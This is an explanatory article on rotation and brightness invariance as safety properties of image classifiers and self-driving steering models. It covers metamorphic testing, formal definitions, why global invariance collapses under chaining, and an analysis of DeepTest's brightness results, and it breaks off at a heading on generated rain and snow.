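# Rotation invariance and brightness invariance as safety properties of image classifiers and self-driving steering models

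## Image classifiers, steering models and the lack of a full specification

An invariance property of a computer vision system is a requirement that the system's output stay the same, or nearly the same, when its input image changes in a stated way. Rotation invariance requires an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, to give the same name when someone turns the picture by a small angle. Brightness invariance requires a steering model, a neural network that turns camera images into a steering angle, to keep the same angle when the same road gets lighter or darker. Researchers who test neural networks often use these two as safety properties, partly because nobody has written down what a classifier or a driving system should do on every possible image.

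### Images, labels and steering angles

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels. In a colour picture, each pixel holds three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, which run from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high is therefore a list of 1,440,000 numbers. The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between these numbers and what a person sees. In their example, a camera pointed at a cat moves, and all the pixels change even though the cat is the same.

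A classifier takes the list and computes a score for each possible label. The slides give a toy example with three labels and a four-pixel picture, whose values are 56 and 231 in the top row and 24 and 2 in the bottom row. For each label, the classifier multiplies the four pixel values by four fixed numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and a constant. The dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9, well above the scores for cat and ship.

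In the toy classifier, adding 10 to every pixel makes the picture slightly brighter. This changes all three scores, but dog still has the highest. Rotating the picture a quarter turn clockwise moves the same four pixel values to different positions, where they are multiplied by different weights, and the label changes to cat.

| Picture | Pixels, row by row | Cat | Dog | Ship | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
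| Original | 56, 231, 24, 2 | −96.8 | 437.9 | 60.75 | dog |
| Brighter by 10 | 66, 241, 34, 12 | −78.8 | 486.9 | 62.25 | dog |
| Quarter turn clockwise | 24, 56, 2, 231 | 440.1 | 116.2 | −56.1 | cat |

(The slides print 61.95 for the original ship score, which leaves out the constant of −1.2. The ranking is the same either way.)

Real classifiers are neural networks, which stack many layers of such weighted sums with a simple operation between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of pictures that people have labelled. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, worked with a network called VGG16, which has about 138 million weights and scores 1,000 labels for a picture 224 pixels square. A last step called softmax usually turns the scores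 into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output is then a ranked list of labels, and the top label counts as the answer.

A steering model uses the same kind of network as an image classifier but outputs a single number. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe one they built at the chip company NVIDIA. It takes the image from one front-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. They used the inverse because the radius of a straight line is infinite, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). They trained the network on about 72 hours of human driving, adjusting its weights to reduce the average squared difference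 between its output and the human driver's steering for each image. They did not explicitly train it to recognise lane markings. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The paper's conclusion lists finding methods to verify the network's robustness among the work still to be done.

A classifier's label either changes or it doesn't, but a steering model outputs a number that nearly always changes a little when the image does. Any requirement that this number "stay the same" therefore needs a tolerance, a stated amount by which it may differ.

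### The missing specification

For some programs, we can say exactly what the right answer is. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) describes how Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small program of his always computed the factorial of its input. Turing could prove this because the factorial has a mathematical definition. There is no such definition for recognising a cat, which is why we use a neural network to do it. Huang and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, which ideally would assign the labels a human would. Under that ideal, the right answer depends on a person's judgement, which a person can give for one picture at a time.

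Driving is even harder to specify. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) says that a complete specification of how a self-driving car should behave under different conditions "essentially involves recreating the logic of a human driver". Even a perfect record of one driver would not be a complete specification, because a car can take the same bend safely at many slightly different steering angles. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* (Pei, Wang and colleagues), an overview of testing tools from largely the same group, goes further and compares a full specification of a deep network to a specification of human brains.

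Written driving rules, such as stopping at red lights and keeping to a lane, are hard to turn into requirements on a steering model because the model's input is a grid of numbers. To express the rule about red lights in terms of pixels, someone would first have to define which grids of numbers contain a red light, which is the same recognition problem again. Requirements are much easier to write when the inputs already represent meaningful quantities. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which should turn the aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left. An engineer can check that requirement directly because the intruder's distance and angle of approach are inputs to the network.

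In practice, developers set aside some labelled pictures, run the network on them and count the errors. The result is an average over pictures like those in the collection, and developers can infer little from it about any particular picture outside the collection. They cannot label all the rest, because even at 32 by 32 pixels, a tiny size common in research, the number of possible colour images has more than 7,000 digits. For a steering model, a recorded answer exists only where a person was steering when the camera took the picture. Nobody has recorded the correct angle for a darkened copy of that picture or for a picture of a new road.

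### Metamorphic relations

Software testers faced this problem long before neural networks drove cars. A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a program's output is right, and *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs that lack one. The method takes a test that a program seems to have passed, derives a new test from it, and checks the two outputs against each other. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest path through a large network of points. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a. In the paper's worked case, a program with one faulty line returns a plausible distance of 34 from c to a. Running it from a to c, and over the two halves of the path separately, exposes the fault.

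An expected relation between the outputs for related inputs is called a metamorphic relation. The sine function provides a simple example. Suppose a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28 degrees, and the tester doesn't know the correct value. The sine of x equals the sine of 180 degrees minus x, so the tester can run the program again on 152 degrees and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong on at least one of the two angles.

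*DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the method to driving models, writes the general form as

$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) \quad \text{for every input } i,$$

where p is the program, f_I is the change to the input and f_O is the change that should follow in the output. In the example above, f_I replaces x by 180 degrees minus x and f_O does nothing. Another fact about the sine, that the sine of −x is minus the sine of x, has an f_O that flips the sign. An invariance property is the case in which f_O leaves the output alone.

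The standard example for driving comes from *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which proposes that a car's steering angle should not change significantly for the same image under different lighting. Suppose a model steers 4 degrees to the left for one video frame, and a tester darkens the frame and runs the model again. If the model now steers 9 degrees to the right, at least one of the two answers is wrong, because the bend in the road has not moved. The tester can tell this without knowing the correct angle, but does have to choose how much difference to allow. Tian and colleagues note that requiring identical angles would raise many false alarms, since small variations are harmless, while too loose a limit would miss real faults.

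The method detects inconsistency, so it can miss a program that is consistently wrong. A sine program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy the relation. Every invariance property has the same weakness. A steering model that always output "straight ahead" would be perfectly invariant to brightness but would drive off the road at corners. Invariance tests therefore make sense only alongside an ordinary measure of accuracy, such as the error against human steering.

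The fact about the sine is a theorem and holds for every angle. The claim about lighting is a judgement about roads and cameras, and it holds only up to a point, because a frame that is darkened far enough no longer contains a visible road. Tian and colleagues run into the same limit with rotation, where they found no automatic way to define the correct steering for an image turned by 30 degrees without knowing what it shows. With a metamorphic relation, testers don't have to specify the right output for every image, which is impossible, but they still need a more modest specification that correctly lists which changes should leave the right output the same.

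### How invariance became a safety property

Researchers had already studied the stability of classifiers under small changes, using names such as "pointwise robustness". Huang and colleagues used this stability to define safety for a single decision, rather than taking the usual statistical approach of measuring how often a classifier errs. The user specifies a region of images around a picture, all of which a human would certainly put in the same class, and a family of permitted manipulations, such as scratches or changes of camera angle or light. The network's decision on the picture is safe if no sequence of those manipulations within the region changes the label.

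To check this, they built DLV, a tool that breaks the region into discrete steps and searches it, first in the picture and then in the network's successive layers. To show why searching the inner layers helps, in a small demonstration they trained a network to sort points on a plane into those above and those below a curve, then tested one point and eight neighbours in a square around it. The network gave all nine the same class, but the class changed elsewhere inside the square. A search with steps chosen in the network's first inner layer found one of these changes. A search is guaranteed to find any misclassification in the region only if its steps are fine enough, and they concede that computing such steps for a large network is impractical.

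On a set of German road signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to find an altered stop sign that the network labelled as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79. Within seconds, it found an altered 80 sign that the network also labelled as a limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.99. These are serious errors, but DLV produced them by making small changes to selected numbers in the image or inside the network, so they are weaker evidence about how the network handles changes in lighting, such as when the sun goes behind a cloud.

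In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues argued that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker can set any pixel to any value. They considered only transformations with an adjustable amount, such as rotating an image by some angle or brightening it by some number. They named rotation invariance for classifiers and steady steering under changed light as safety properties to verify. The same year, Tian and colleagues tested steering models under altered light, weather and camera position. "Safety" is a somewhat loose term for these properties. Albarghouthi uses it for requirements that a system never reach a bad state, and uses "robustness" for the requirement that small changes to the input not change the output. By these definitions, a classifier that changes its label after a small change to the image is not robust, but whether it is also unsafe depends on what the car does next.

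Driving systems have since moved beyond using a single camera to produce a single number. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several kinds of sensor indispensable. *AppleVLM* (2026) describes driving networks that output either control actions or waypoints, which are points along a planned path that a separate controller converts into steering.

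## What an invariance property states

### Local and global safety

Pei and colleagues build their definitions from four parts. The model is a function f that turns an image x into an output. A transformation T(x; c) turns x into a changed image, where c is the adjustable amount, such as an angle. The range C contains all the values that c may take. Finally, a checker P inspects the output for the changed image and returns true or false. The model is locally safe for the image x if

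$$P(f(T(x;c))) \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

A single failing value of c makes the model locally unsafe for that image. The model is globally safe if it is locally safe for every possible image.

The checker could test for almost anything, including whether the car crashes. It expresses an invariance property when it compares the model's output for the changed image with its output for the original. Pei and colleagues make this comparison differently for labels and for numbers.

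For a classifier, let f(x, k) be the k labels that it ranks highest for x. The classifier is k-safe for x if

$$f(T(x;c),1) \subseteq f(x,k) \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

which means that the top label after the change must be among the original top k. Suppose a classifier ranks a photograph as tabby cat, then tiger cat, then lynx. After a turn of 1 degree the top label is still tabby cat, but after 2 degrees it is tiger cat. This violates 1-safety and satisfies 2-safety. If a turn of −2 degrees makes lynx the top label, the classifier fails 2-safety as well.

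A larger k allows more confusions between labels that the network ranks highly, and some of these can be harmful. If a network ranks "stop" first and "speed limit 30" second for a sign, 2-safety allows it to classify the rotated sign as "speed limit 30". *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) offers an alternative that seems better suited to road signs, in which the designer names a label that the changed picture must not receive. For example, the designer can allow a picture of a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

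For a model that outputs a number, t-safety sets a tolerance t:

$$|f(T(x;c)) - f(x)| \le t \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

Suppose a steering model outputs 0.20 for a video frame and t is 0.1. Its output for every changed version of the frame must be between 0.10 and 0.30. If it outputs 0.13 for a darker version and 0.28 for a brighter one, both pass, even though they differ by 0.15, because each output is compared only with the output for the original frame. An output of 0.33 for a still brighter version violates the property. Pei and colleagues' experiments set k to 1 and t to 0.1, with rotations from −2 to 2 degrees and brightness changes from −100 to 100.

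### Invariance and accuracy

None of these formulas refers to the correct output, so a model that always steers straight ahead is t-safe for every image, every range and every t. A classifier that labels a stop sign "parking meter" at every angle is also 1-safe.

If the right label stays the same over the whole range of changes, a classifier that labels every changed version correctly is also invariant.

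Some researchers include correctness in the definition. The strictest robustness measure in Mu and Lim's *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) counts an image only if the classifier correctly labels both the image and every permitted variation of it, so the score cannot exceed the classifier's ordinary accuracy. A score based on 1-safety is not comparable, because it also counts images to which the classifier consistently gives the same wrong label, and it can therefore exceed that accuracy.

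### Invariance and pixel noise

Much robustness research concerns pixel noise, where every number in the image may change separately by a small amount. Pei and colleagues show that their framework also covers this case, with T(x; c) = x + c, where c is now a grid of changes. Pixel noise allows far more changed images than a brightness shift does. Brightening or darkening a picture by a whole number up to 100 produces at most 200 new versions. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, and if each may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, the number of possible versions has more than 71,000 digits.

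A condition meant to express brightness invariance can easily cover other changes too. Albarghouthi illustrates a brightness property with the condition that each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.1 away from its original value. This allows uniform brightening by 0.1, but also faint speckle that no change in the light would cause. A network that satisfies the property is therefore invariant to brightness changes of up to 0.1. If a network fails, the cause may be a speckle pattern, in which case the failure is not evidence about lighting.

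Resistance to pixel noise does not guarantee resistance to rotation. When a white stroke on a black background turns slightly, the pixels at its edge jump from black to white, which is ten times the change that Albarghouthi's condition allows. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports that networks trained to withstand pixel noise can still be highly vulnerable to camera movement. For camera tilts of up to 5 degrees up or down, the paper's method proved the label stable in only 5% of test cases with handwritten digits and 10% with small colour photographs.

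### The chaining argument

A global safety property applies to every image, including images that have already been transformed. This is a problem, even though global safety seems a natural goal for a car that keeps meeting images nobody has tested. Van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, use the fact that a transformed image is itself an image to show that a function strictly invariant to some transformations must also be invariant to any sequence of them.

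Take a classifier that must keep its label when any image turns by up to 2 degrees. Let x₀ be a handwritten 6, let x₁ be x₀ turned by 2 degrees, let x₂ be x₁ turned by another 2 degrees, and so on. The property applies at every step, so

$$f(x_0) = f(x_1) = f(x_2) = \dots = f(x_{90}).$$

If rotating an image by 2 degrees must never change its label, then ninety such rotations must not change it either. Together they turn the image 180 degrees, which makes a 6 into a 9, so the classifier must give both digits the same label. Networks that ignore rotation have this problem in practice. In *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023), a network grouped digits by features that do not depend on their angle. It did poorly on 6s and 9s, and its accuracy was significantly higher without the 9s.

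The result is worse for brightness. Adding 100 to every pixel three times turns any picture blank white, because even a black pixel would reach 300 and the maximum is 255. Under global 1-safety, every picture must then have the same label as the blank one, so all pictures must share one label. Narrowing the range doesn't help, because even if the property covers a change of only one level, 255 steps lead to the same blank picture.

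Pixel noise leads to the same collapse. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, ten steps can turn any photograph into any other. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by moving in a straight line from an image with one label to an image with another. The label has to change somewhere along the line, so the images just before and after that point are close together but have different labels.

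Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen go further and state that no classifier with more than one label can satisfy the global property for any non-trivial change. This is too strong for rotation, because a classifier that used only the centre pixel would keep its label under every rotation and could still label bright and dark centres differently. For rotation, the chain rules out only classifiers that distinguish a picture from a rotated copy of itself, as any digit classifier must.

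For a steering model, the equalities become inequalities. Each step may move the output by t, so after n steps

$$|f(x_n) - f(x_0)| \le n\,t.$$

This is consistent, but it can have odd effects. If t is 0.1 and brightness steps can be up to 100, every image is within three steps of blank white, so every output is within 0.3 of the output for blank white. The outputs for any two images, even a sharp left bend and a sharp right bend, can then differ by at most 0.6. With steps of up to 10, the chain has up to 26 steps and the outputs can differ by up to 5.2, which may be more than the steering's full range. A global t-safety requirement can therefore limit how far the car turns or limit almost nothing, depending on t and the maximum brightness step, even when both values look reasonable for a single image.

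### Cropping, interpolation and natural images

Ninety turns may not produce an exact upside-down copy, because turning a rectangular picture pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves gaps, which the program has to fill, often with black. But everything inside the largest circle that fits in the frame stays in view, and a centred digit mostly lies there.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines an invariant as a property that holds for all inputs. Its example is a pedestrian detector whose answer should not change when the content of the image moves one pixel to the right. If the image is 800 pixels wide, and the program crops whatever moves past the edge and fills the gap with black, 800 such moves leave a completely black image. The detector must then report a pedestrian if the original showed one and no pedestrian if the original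 showed an empty road, which is impossible because both originals end as the same black image.

A better objection to the chain of small turns concerns interpolation. After a small turn, most pixels land between grid positions, and the rotation that Pei and colleagues analyse moves each one to the nearest position. A 2-degree turn moves a pixel by about 0.035 times its distance from the centre, so a pixel within 14 grid steps of the centre moves less than half a step and rounds back to where it started. On a digit 28 pixels square, that covers everything except the area near the corners. Ninety such turns in a row therefore leave the 6 as it was instead of rotating it.

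However, a program that blends neighbouring pixels instead of rounding does turn the digit. Each step loses a little sharpness, but on a large picture with a good blending formula the result is a blurry but readable 9. Quarter turns need no interpolation because, as *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (2016) notes, they only rearrange the pixels. If a property's range includes 90 degrees, two steps therefore produce the exact upside-down picture. Whole-number brightness steps don't need interpolation either.

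The remaining reply is that nobody wanted the property to hold for every grid of pixels, since most possible images, as Albarghouthi points out, are meaningless noise whose labels don't matter. The same point limits what some impossibility results show. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves that on a large enough grid, changing a vanishingly small share of the pixels can change the label of most images in every class but one. Those images are mostly noise, so the theorem doesn't show how photographs behave.

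Suppose the property applies only to upright, natural pictures. A 6 turned by 2 degrees must keep its label, but if the turned picture is no longer upright, the property does not apply to it, and the chain stops after one step. In practice the chain runs a little longer, because real handwriting leans. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) observes that handedness and the position of the paper spread the angles of each digit over a moderate range, and argues for considering only small rotations. If natural 6s lean by up to 15 degrees, a property with a range of 2 degrees covers 6s only up to 17 degrees, which is still far from any 9.

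An invariance property requires a gap between images with different labels. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for pixel noise: if a classifier keeps its label within a distance ε of every image in a set, then any two images in the set with different labels are more than 2ε apart. The same reasoning works for angles. If a classifier keeps its label under rotations of up to 2 degrees, two pictures with different labels cannot be only 3 degrees apart, because the picture halfway between them would be within 2 degrees of both and would need both labels.

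Restricting the property to natural images works less well for brightness. A camera on a real car records the same road at noon, at dusk and at night, so a long chain of darker and darker pictures can consist entirely of natural images and continue until the road is no longer visible. A brightness property therefore needs to limit how dark or washed out the pictures may be, as well as how much the brightness may change.

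### A property that a useful model can satisfy

The version that survives these objections names a set of images S as well as a range and a tolerance:

$$|f(T(x;c)) - f(x)| \le t \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } c \in C.$$

For a classifier, the condition on the labels replaces the inequality. The changed images are not automatically in S, and the right answer has to stay the same, or nearly the same, over the whole range of changes. The invariance property is a collection of local properties, one for each image in S. The term "global" is best avoided here because *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed meaning for it.

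S is hard to define because, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note, a formal description of the meaningful images generally doesn't exist. This is the same problem of a missing specification. A finite list of test pictures avoids it but covers nothing outside the list. Another option is a precondition, a test that an image must pass before the property applies. Salay and Czarnecki include preconditions in their scheme for partial specifications. *SeFaR* (2026), a recent testing method, defines stability over all inputs but also uses requirements that apply only to inputs meeting a precondition. For steering, a precondition might be that the lane markings are visible, which is as hard to define in pixels as a red light.

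Three other proposals avoid describing natural images and change what the model has to do:

- Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen apply the property only where the top score leads the next one by at least a set margin. Suppose the margin is 5 and the top score for a 6 leads by 8. A turn may cut the lead to 3 without changing the label. The turned picture is then below the margin, so the chain ends.
- Leino and colleagues let the classifier decline to answer. Two images close together may not receive different labels, but either may receive none, so any path from the 6s to the 9s has to cross a band where the classifier abstains.
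- Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, require similar scores for nearby inputs in place of identical labels, within a chosen region of inputs.

Each of these is consistent but has a gap. A network can score one label far above the others and still be wrong. A classifier that always abstains satisfies the property, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. And if two scores move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label changes even though the scores are nearly the same. For photographs from a known camera, a named set of images seems the clearest choice, because an engineer can look at the set and dispute it.

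### Every image or a share of images

Requiring the property to hold for every image is strict, even over a sensible set, because one counterexample refutes it. Most published results instead give the share of tested images for which the property holds. Pei and colleagues checked the MobileNet classifier on 100,000 photographs and found no violations in 28.5% to 34.6% of them for four kinds of change, while the classifier's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%. For a camera rolling by up to 5 degrees, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* gives shares of 61% for handwritten digits, 69% for small photographs and 0% for traffic signs.

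A percentage can also refer to changed versions instead of images. van der Wilk and colleagues define "insensitivity" in this way, as a limit on the probability that a random transformation moves the output too far. *gRoMA* (2023) likewise replaces a yes-or-no definition with the probability that a random small change leaves a label's score nearly the same. The two kinds of share can give very different impressions of a model. Suppose a tester checks two models on 100 images, with 200 brightness levels for each image:

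| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1 on each image | 100, all on one image |
| Images with no violation | 0% | 99% |
| Changed versions with no violation | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Model A occasionally fails on every road, and Model B fails badly on one road. A requirement that 99% of cases pass would either accept both models or reject only Model A, depending on what counts as a case.

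The share of images for which the property holds is also hard to measure exactly. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that many proof methods fail on some images where the property holds, so the share they prove is a lower limit. Mu and Lim explain that a search for violations may miss some, so the share of images where it finds none is an upper limit. They say the gap between the two limits is often substantial.

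The share of violations measured on one collection of images applies to other images only if the collection is a random sample of them. If 1% of a camera's frames had a violation, a random sample of 300 frames would contain no violations about 5% of the time. Finding no violations in such a sample is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% of the camera's frames have one. It is no evidence about frames from a different camera, or about night driving if the sample contains only daytime frames.

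## Brightness changes and the steering angle

### Adding, multiplying and clipping

The simplest way to brighten a picture is to add the same number to every pixel value. Multiplying every value by the same number changes the contrast as well. In a tutorial for OpenCV, a free library of image-processing functions, Huamán combines the two in one formula:

$$g = \alpha f + \beta$$

Here f is the old pixel value, g is the new one, α is the gain and β is the added constant. The program clips the result, replacing values above 255 with 255 and values below 0 with 0.

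Suppose a pale road surface has a pixel value of 180 and the white lane line painted on it has a value of 240.

| Change | Road | Line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 240 | 60 |
| Add 50 | 230 | 255 | 25 |
| Add 100 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Subtract 100 | 80 | 140 | 60 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 90 | 120 | 30 |
| Multiply by 1.3 | 234 | 255 | 21 |
| Gamma of 0.4 | 222 | 249 | 27 |

Adding 100 to pixel values of 180 and 240 gives 280 and 340, which both clip to 255, so the edge between the road and the line disappears. Darkening the picture again doesn't bring it back, because subtracting 100 leaves both pixels at 155. Clipping can also change colours. Adding 100 to a red traffic light with red, green and blue values of 250, 60 and 40 gives 255, 160 and 140, which is pale pink.

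Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the differences between pixels until some of them clip. Small brightness shifts are therefore an easy test for many networks, because their early layers tend to contain filters that subtract neighbouring pixels from each other. A filter that subtracts the road pixel from the line pixel outputs 60 both before and after the program adds 15. If the program adds more than 15, the line pixel clips at 255 and the output falls. So the difficulty of a brightness test depends heavily on how many pixels reach 255 or 0, which varies from frame to frame even when the constant is the same.

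The last row of the table uses gamma correction, which brightens dark pixels more than light ones:

$$g = 255\left(\frac{f}{255}\right)^{\gamma}$$

In Huamán's example, multiplying the pixel values of an underexposed photograph by 1.3 and adding 40 brightens it but washes out the clouds. Gamma correction with a gamma of 0.4 also brightens the photograph, without clipping any pixel values.

### What light does on a real road

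Doubling the sunlight on a scene doubles the light that reaches the camera from every part of it, so a change in sunlight is closer to a gain than to an added constant, at least before the camera applies its own gamma-like curve. An added constant is more like thin haze or stray light inside the lens, which spreads a similar amount of light over the whole picture. Huamán notes that raising the constant can make a picture look slightly veiled.

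Cameras also correct for changes in light. In a darker scene, automatic exposure collects light for longer or amplifies the signal, so the average pixel value may hardly change between a bright noon and a dull afternoon. But the correction takes a moment, so when a car leaves a tunnel, the exposure is still set for the dark and much of the frame clips to white. Adding a large constant to the pixel values imitates this effect fairly well.

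Adding a single value β to every pixel cannot reproduce most changes in real light. Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive gain and applying a gamma curve all treat equal pixels equally, and none of them can make a darker pixel brighter than its neighbour. Changes in real light often do. A white line in the shadow of a tree can be darker than the sunlit asphalt beside it. A road sign may be darker than the sky behind it by day, but at night it reflects the headlights and is among the brightest things in the picture. Headlights also light the near part of the road and leave the rest black, and a low sun puts glare in one part of the picture. Night pictures also contain random speckle, because the camera amplifies noise along with the weak signal, whereas subtracting 100 from every pixel of a daytime photograph adds no speckle.

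Programmers can imitate some of these effects separately. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, Oinar and Kim (2022) trained steering models on pictures with artificial shadows, made by choosing random points and darkening the picture on one side of them. Such a shadow adds a new edge to the road, which changing every pixel's brightness by a constant cannot do.

Low contrast between bright surfaces has contributed to at least one death. Tian and colleagues list a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in which the camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. They also list a 2014 Hyundai crash that happened after the car's sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain and the direction of the sun, according to the report they quote.

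### DeepTest's brightness experiment

Tian and colleagues built DeepTest in 2017 to find such failures automatically. They tested three steering models from a contest run by Udacity, an online education company, in which teams predicted a human driver's steering from video. The models were Rambo (second place), Chauffeur (third) and Epoch (sixth). Epoch's trained weights were not public, so the researchers trained it using its team's instructions.

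All three designs had some protection against changes in brightness:

- Rambo's input is the difference between successive frames. If every frame gets brighter by 50, the difference stays the same unless pixels clip.
- Chauffeur first applies histogram equalisation, which reassigns brightness values according to how many pixels in the picture are darker. Tian and colleagues' published code includes this step.
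- Epoch's team trained it on pictures with random changes in brightness, according to Oinar and Kim.

DeepTest brightened frames by 10, 20 and so on up to 100. These tests never darkened a frame, so they contain nothing like dusk or night. For each changed frame, the tool checked the relation

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's steering angle for frame i and $\theta_{ti}$ is the model's output for the changed frame. $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the model's mean squared error on the unchanged frames, and λ sets how much larger the squared error on a changed frame may be.

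With λ at 5, the tool reported 97 brightness errors for Chauffeur, 32 for Epoch and 15 for Rambo. Brightness changes accounted for 144 of the 330 errors reported for simple changes, more than blurring, shifting, rotating or any other simple change. Tian and colleagues applied ten brightness shifts to each of 1,000 frames in their other experiments. If they did the same here, Chauffeur failed on about 1% of its 10,000 brightened frames.

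These counts depend strongly on λ. The 330 errors from simple changes rise to 23,391 when λ is 1 and fall to 3 when it is 10. The counts also depend on a filter that drops a setting, such as "brighten by 100", if it moves the model's average error by more than 0.03. The filter is meant for changes like large rotations, but it also removes any brightness shift that makes a model fail on most frames. A model that failed completely at 100 would therefore have no errors counted at that setting. The counts measure occasional failures at settings the model usually handles.

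The tool reported 6,339 errors in total, including those from rain, fog and combinations of changes, and 4,112 of them came from Rambo in fog. Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 to be false positives, where the steering was actually safe. Only 27 of the false positives came from simple changes, and the paper gives no separate figure for brightness. Tian and colleagues call the check subjective and approximate. It covered only reported errors, so it gives no estimate of how many the tool missed.

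### The tolerance in degrees

The paper divides steering angles by the maximum of 25 degrees, so 1 means fully turned. It gives Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06. With λ at 5, the squared error may reach 0.30, which corresponds to a steering error of about 13.7 degrees (√0.30 ≈ 0.548, multiplied by 25). On a straight road, an error of that size would make a car with 2.8 metres between its axles turn in a circle with a radius of less than 12 metres.

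The 0.06 that Tian and colleagues list as Rambo's reported "MSE" is almost certainly a root mean squared error (RMSE). Oinar and Kim report that Udacity scored its contest by RMSE and that Rambo's final score was 0.056. In Tian and colleagues' published code, the function that measures a model's accuracy takes the square root of the mean squared error, and the program prints the result as "mse".

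If 0.06 is the root mean squared error, the mean squared error is 0.06² = 0.0036. Five times that is 0.018, whose square root is 0.134, or about 3.4 degrees. The same car would then turn in a circle with a radius of about 48 metres.

| Model | Published error | Tolerance if mean squared | Tolerance if root mean squared | Brightness errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 13.7° | 3.4° | 97 |
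| Epoch | 0.10 | 17.7° | 5.6° | 32 |
| Rambo | 0.05 | 12.5° | 2.8° | 15 |

The published code doesn't include the script for the λ test, so it is unclear which number the formula used. If the script computed the true mean squared error, 0.0036, Chauffeur's tolerance was about 3.4 degrees, but if it used the mislabelled 0.06, the tolerance was 13.7 degrees. The filter's limit of 0.03 suggests that the script used 0.06, since the limit is half of 0.06 but more than eight times 0.0036. The conversion to degrees is also uncertain, because the code uses the recorded steering wheel angle without dividing it by 25.

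Under either interpretation, a less accurate model gets a looser tolerance. With the root mean squared interpretation, Epoch is allowed to be wrong by up to twice as much as Rambo, so its 32 errors and Rambo's 15 come from tests that are not equally strict. A fixed tolerance in degrees would make the two counts comparable.

### Comparison with a human driver

DeepTest's relation compares the model's output for the changed frame with the human driver's steering, not with the model's output for the original frame, so it is not a pure invariance property. Suppose the tolerance is 3.4 degrees and the human drove straight ahead. A model passes if it steers 3 degrees left on the original frame and 3 degrees right on the brightened one, even though its output changed by 6 degrees. It fails if it steers 4 degrees left on both frames.

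Some of DeepTest's errors may therefore be ordinary mistakes unrelated to brightness, and one badly handled frame could count up to ten times, once for each brightness shift. Such mistakes probably don't account for most of the errors. Across all types of image change, Tian and colleagues report an average error of 0.41 for the frames that violated the relation and 0.035 for their originals. They don't give these figures for brightness alone.

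Chauffeur's 97 errors are still surprising. Histogram equalisation depends only on the order of the pixels from dark to light, and adding the same constant to every pixel keeps that order. If no pixel values clip, Chauffeur's network should receive the same picture before and after brightening, and its output should not change. Clipping can explain some of the errors, although Chauffeur discards the upper half of each frame, where the bright sky usually is.

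The code suggests another explanation. Tian and colleagues' script for Chauffeur passes the constant to OpenCV's addition function as a single number. In Python, OpenCV normally adds such a number only to a colour picture's first channel, which is blue. Adding 100 to blue alone raises the overall brightness by only about 11 levels and tints the road blue. If the 97 errors came from this script, they mostly reflect sensitivity to colour. Another script in the same collection, which searches for combinations of changes, adds the constant to all three channels.

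Tian and colleagues also tried to repair the Epoch model by retraining it. They added rain and fog to recorded frames, retrained the model on its original training data plus a random 66% of the altered frames, and tested it on the remaining 34%. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on unchanged frames. They did not retrain it on brightened frames. The test also favours the retrained model, because neighbouring video frames look almost the same and a random split puts near-copies of training frames in the test set.

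### Generated rain and snow

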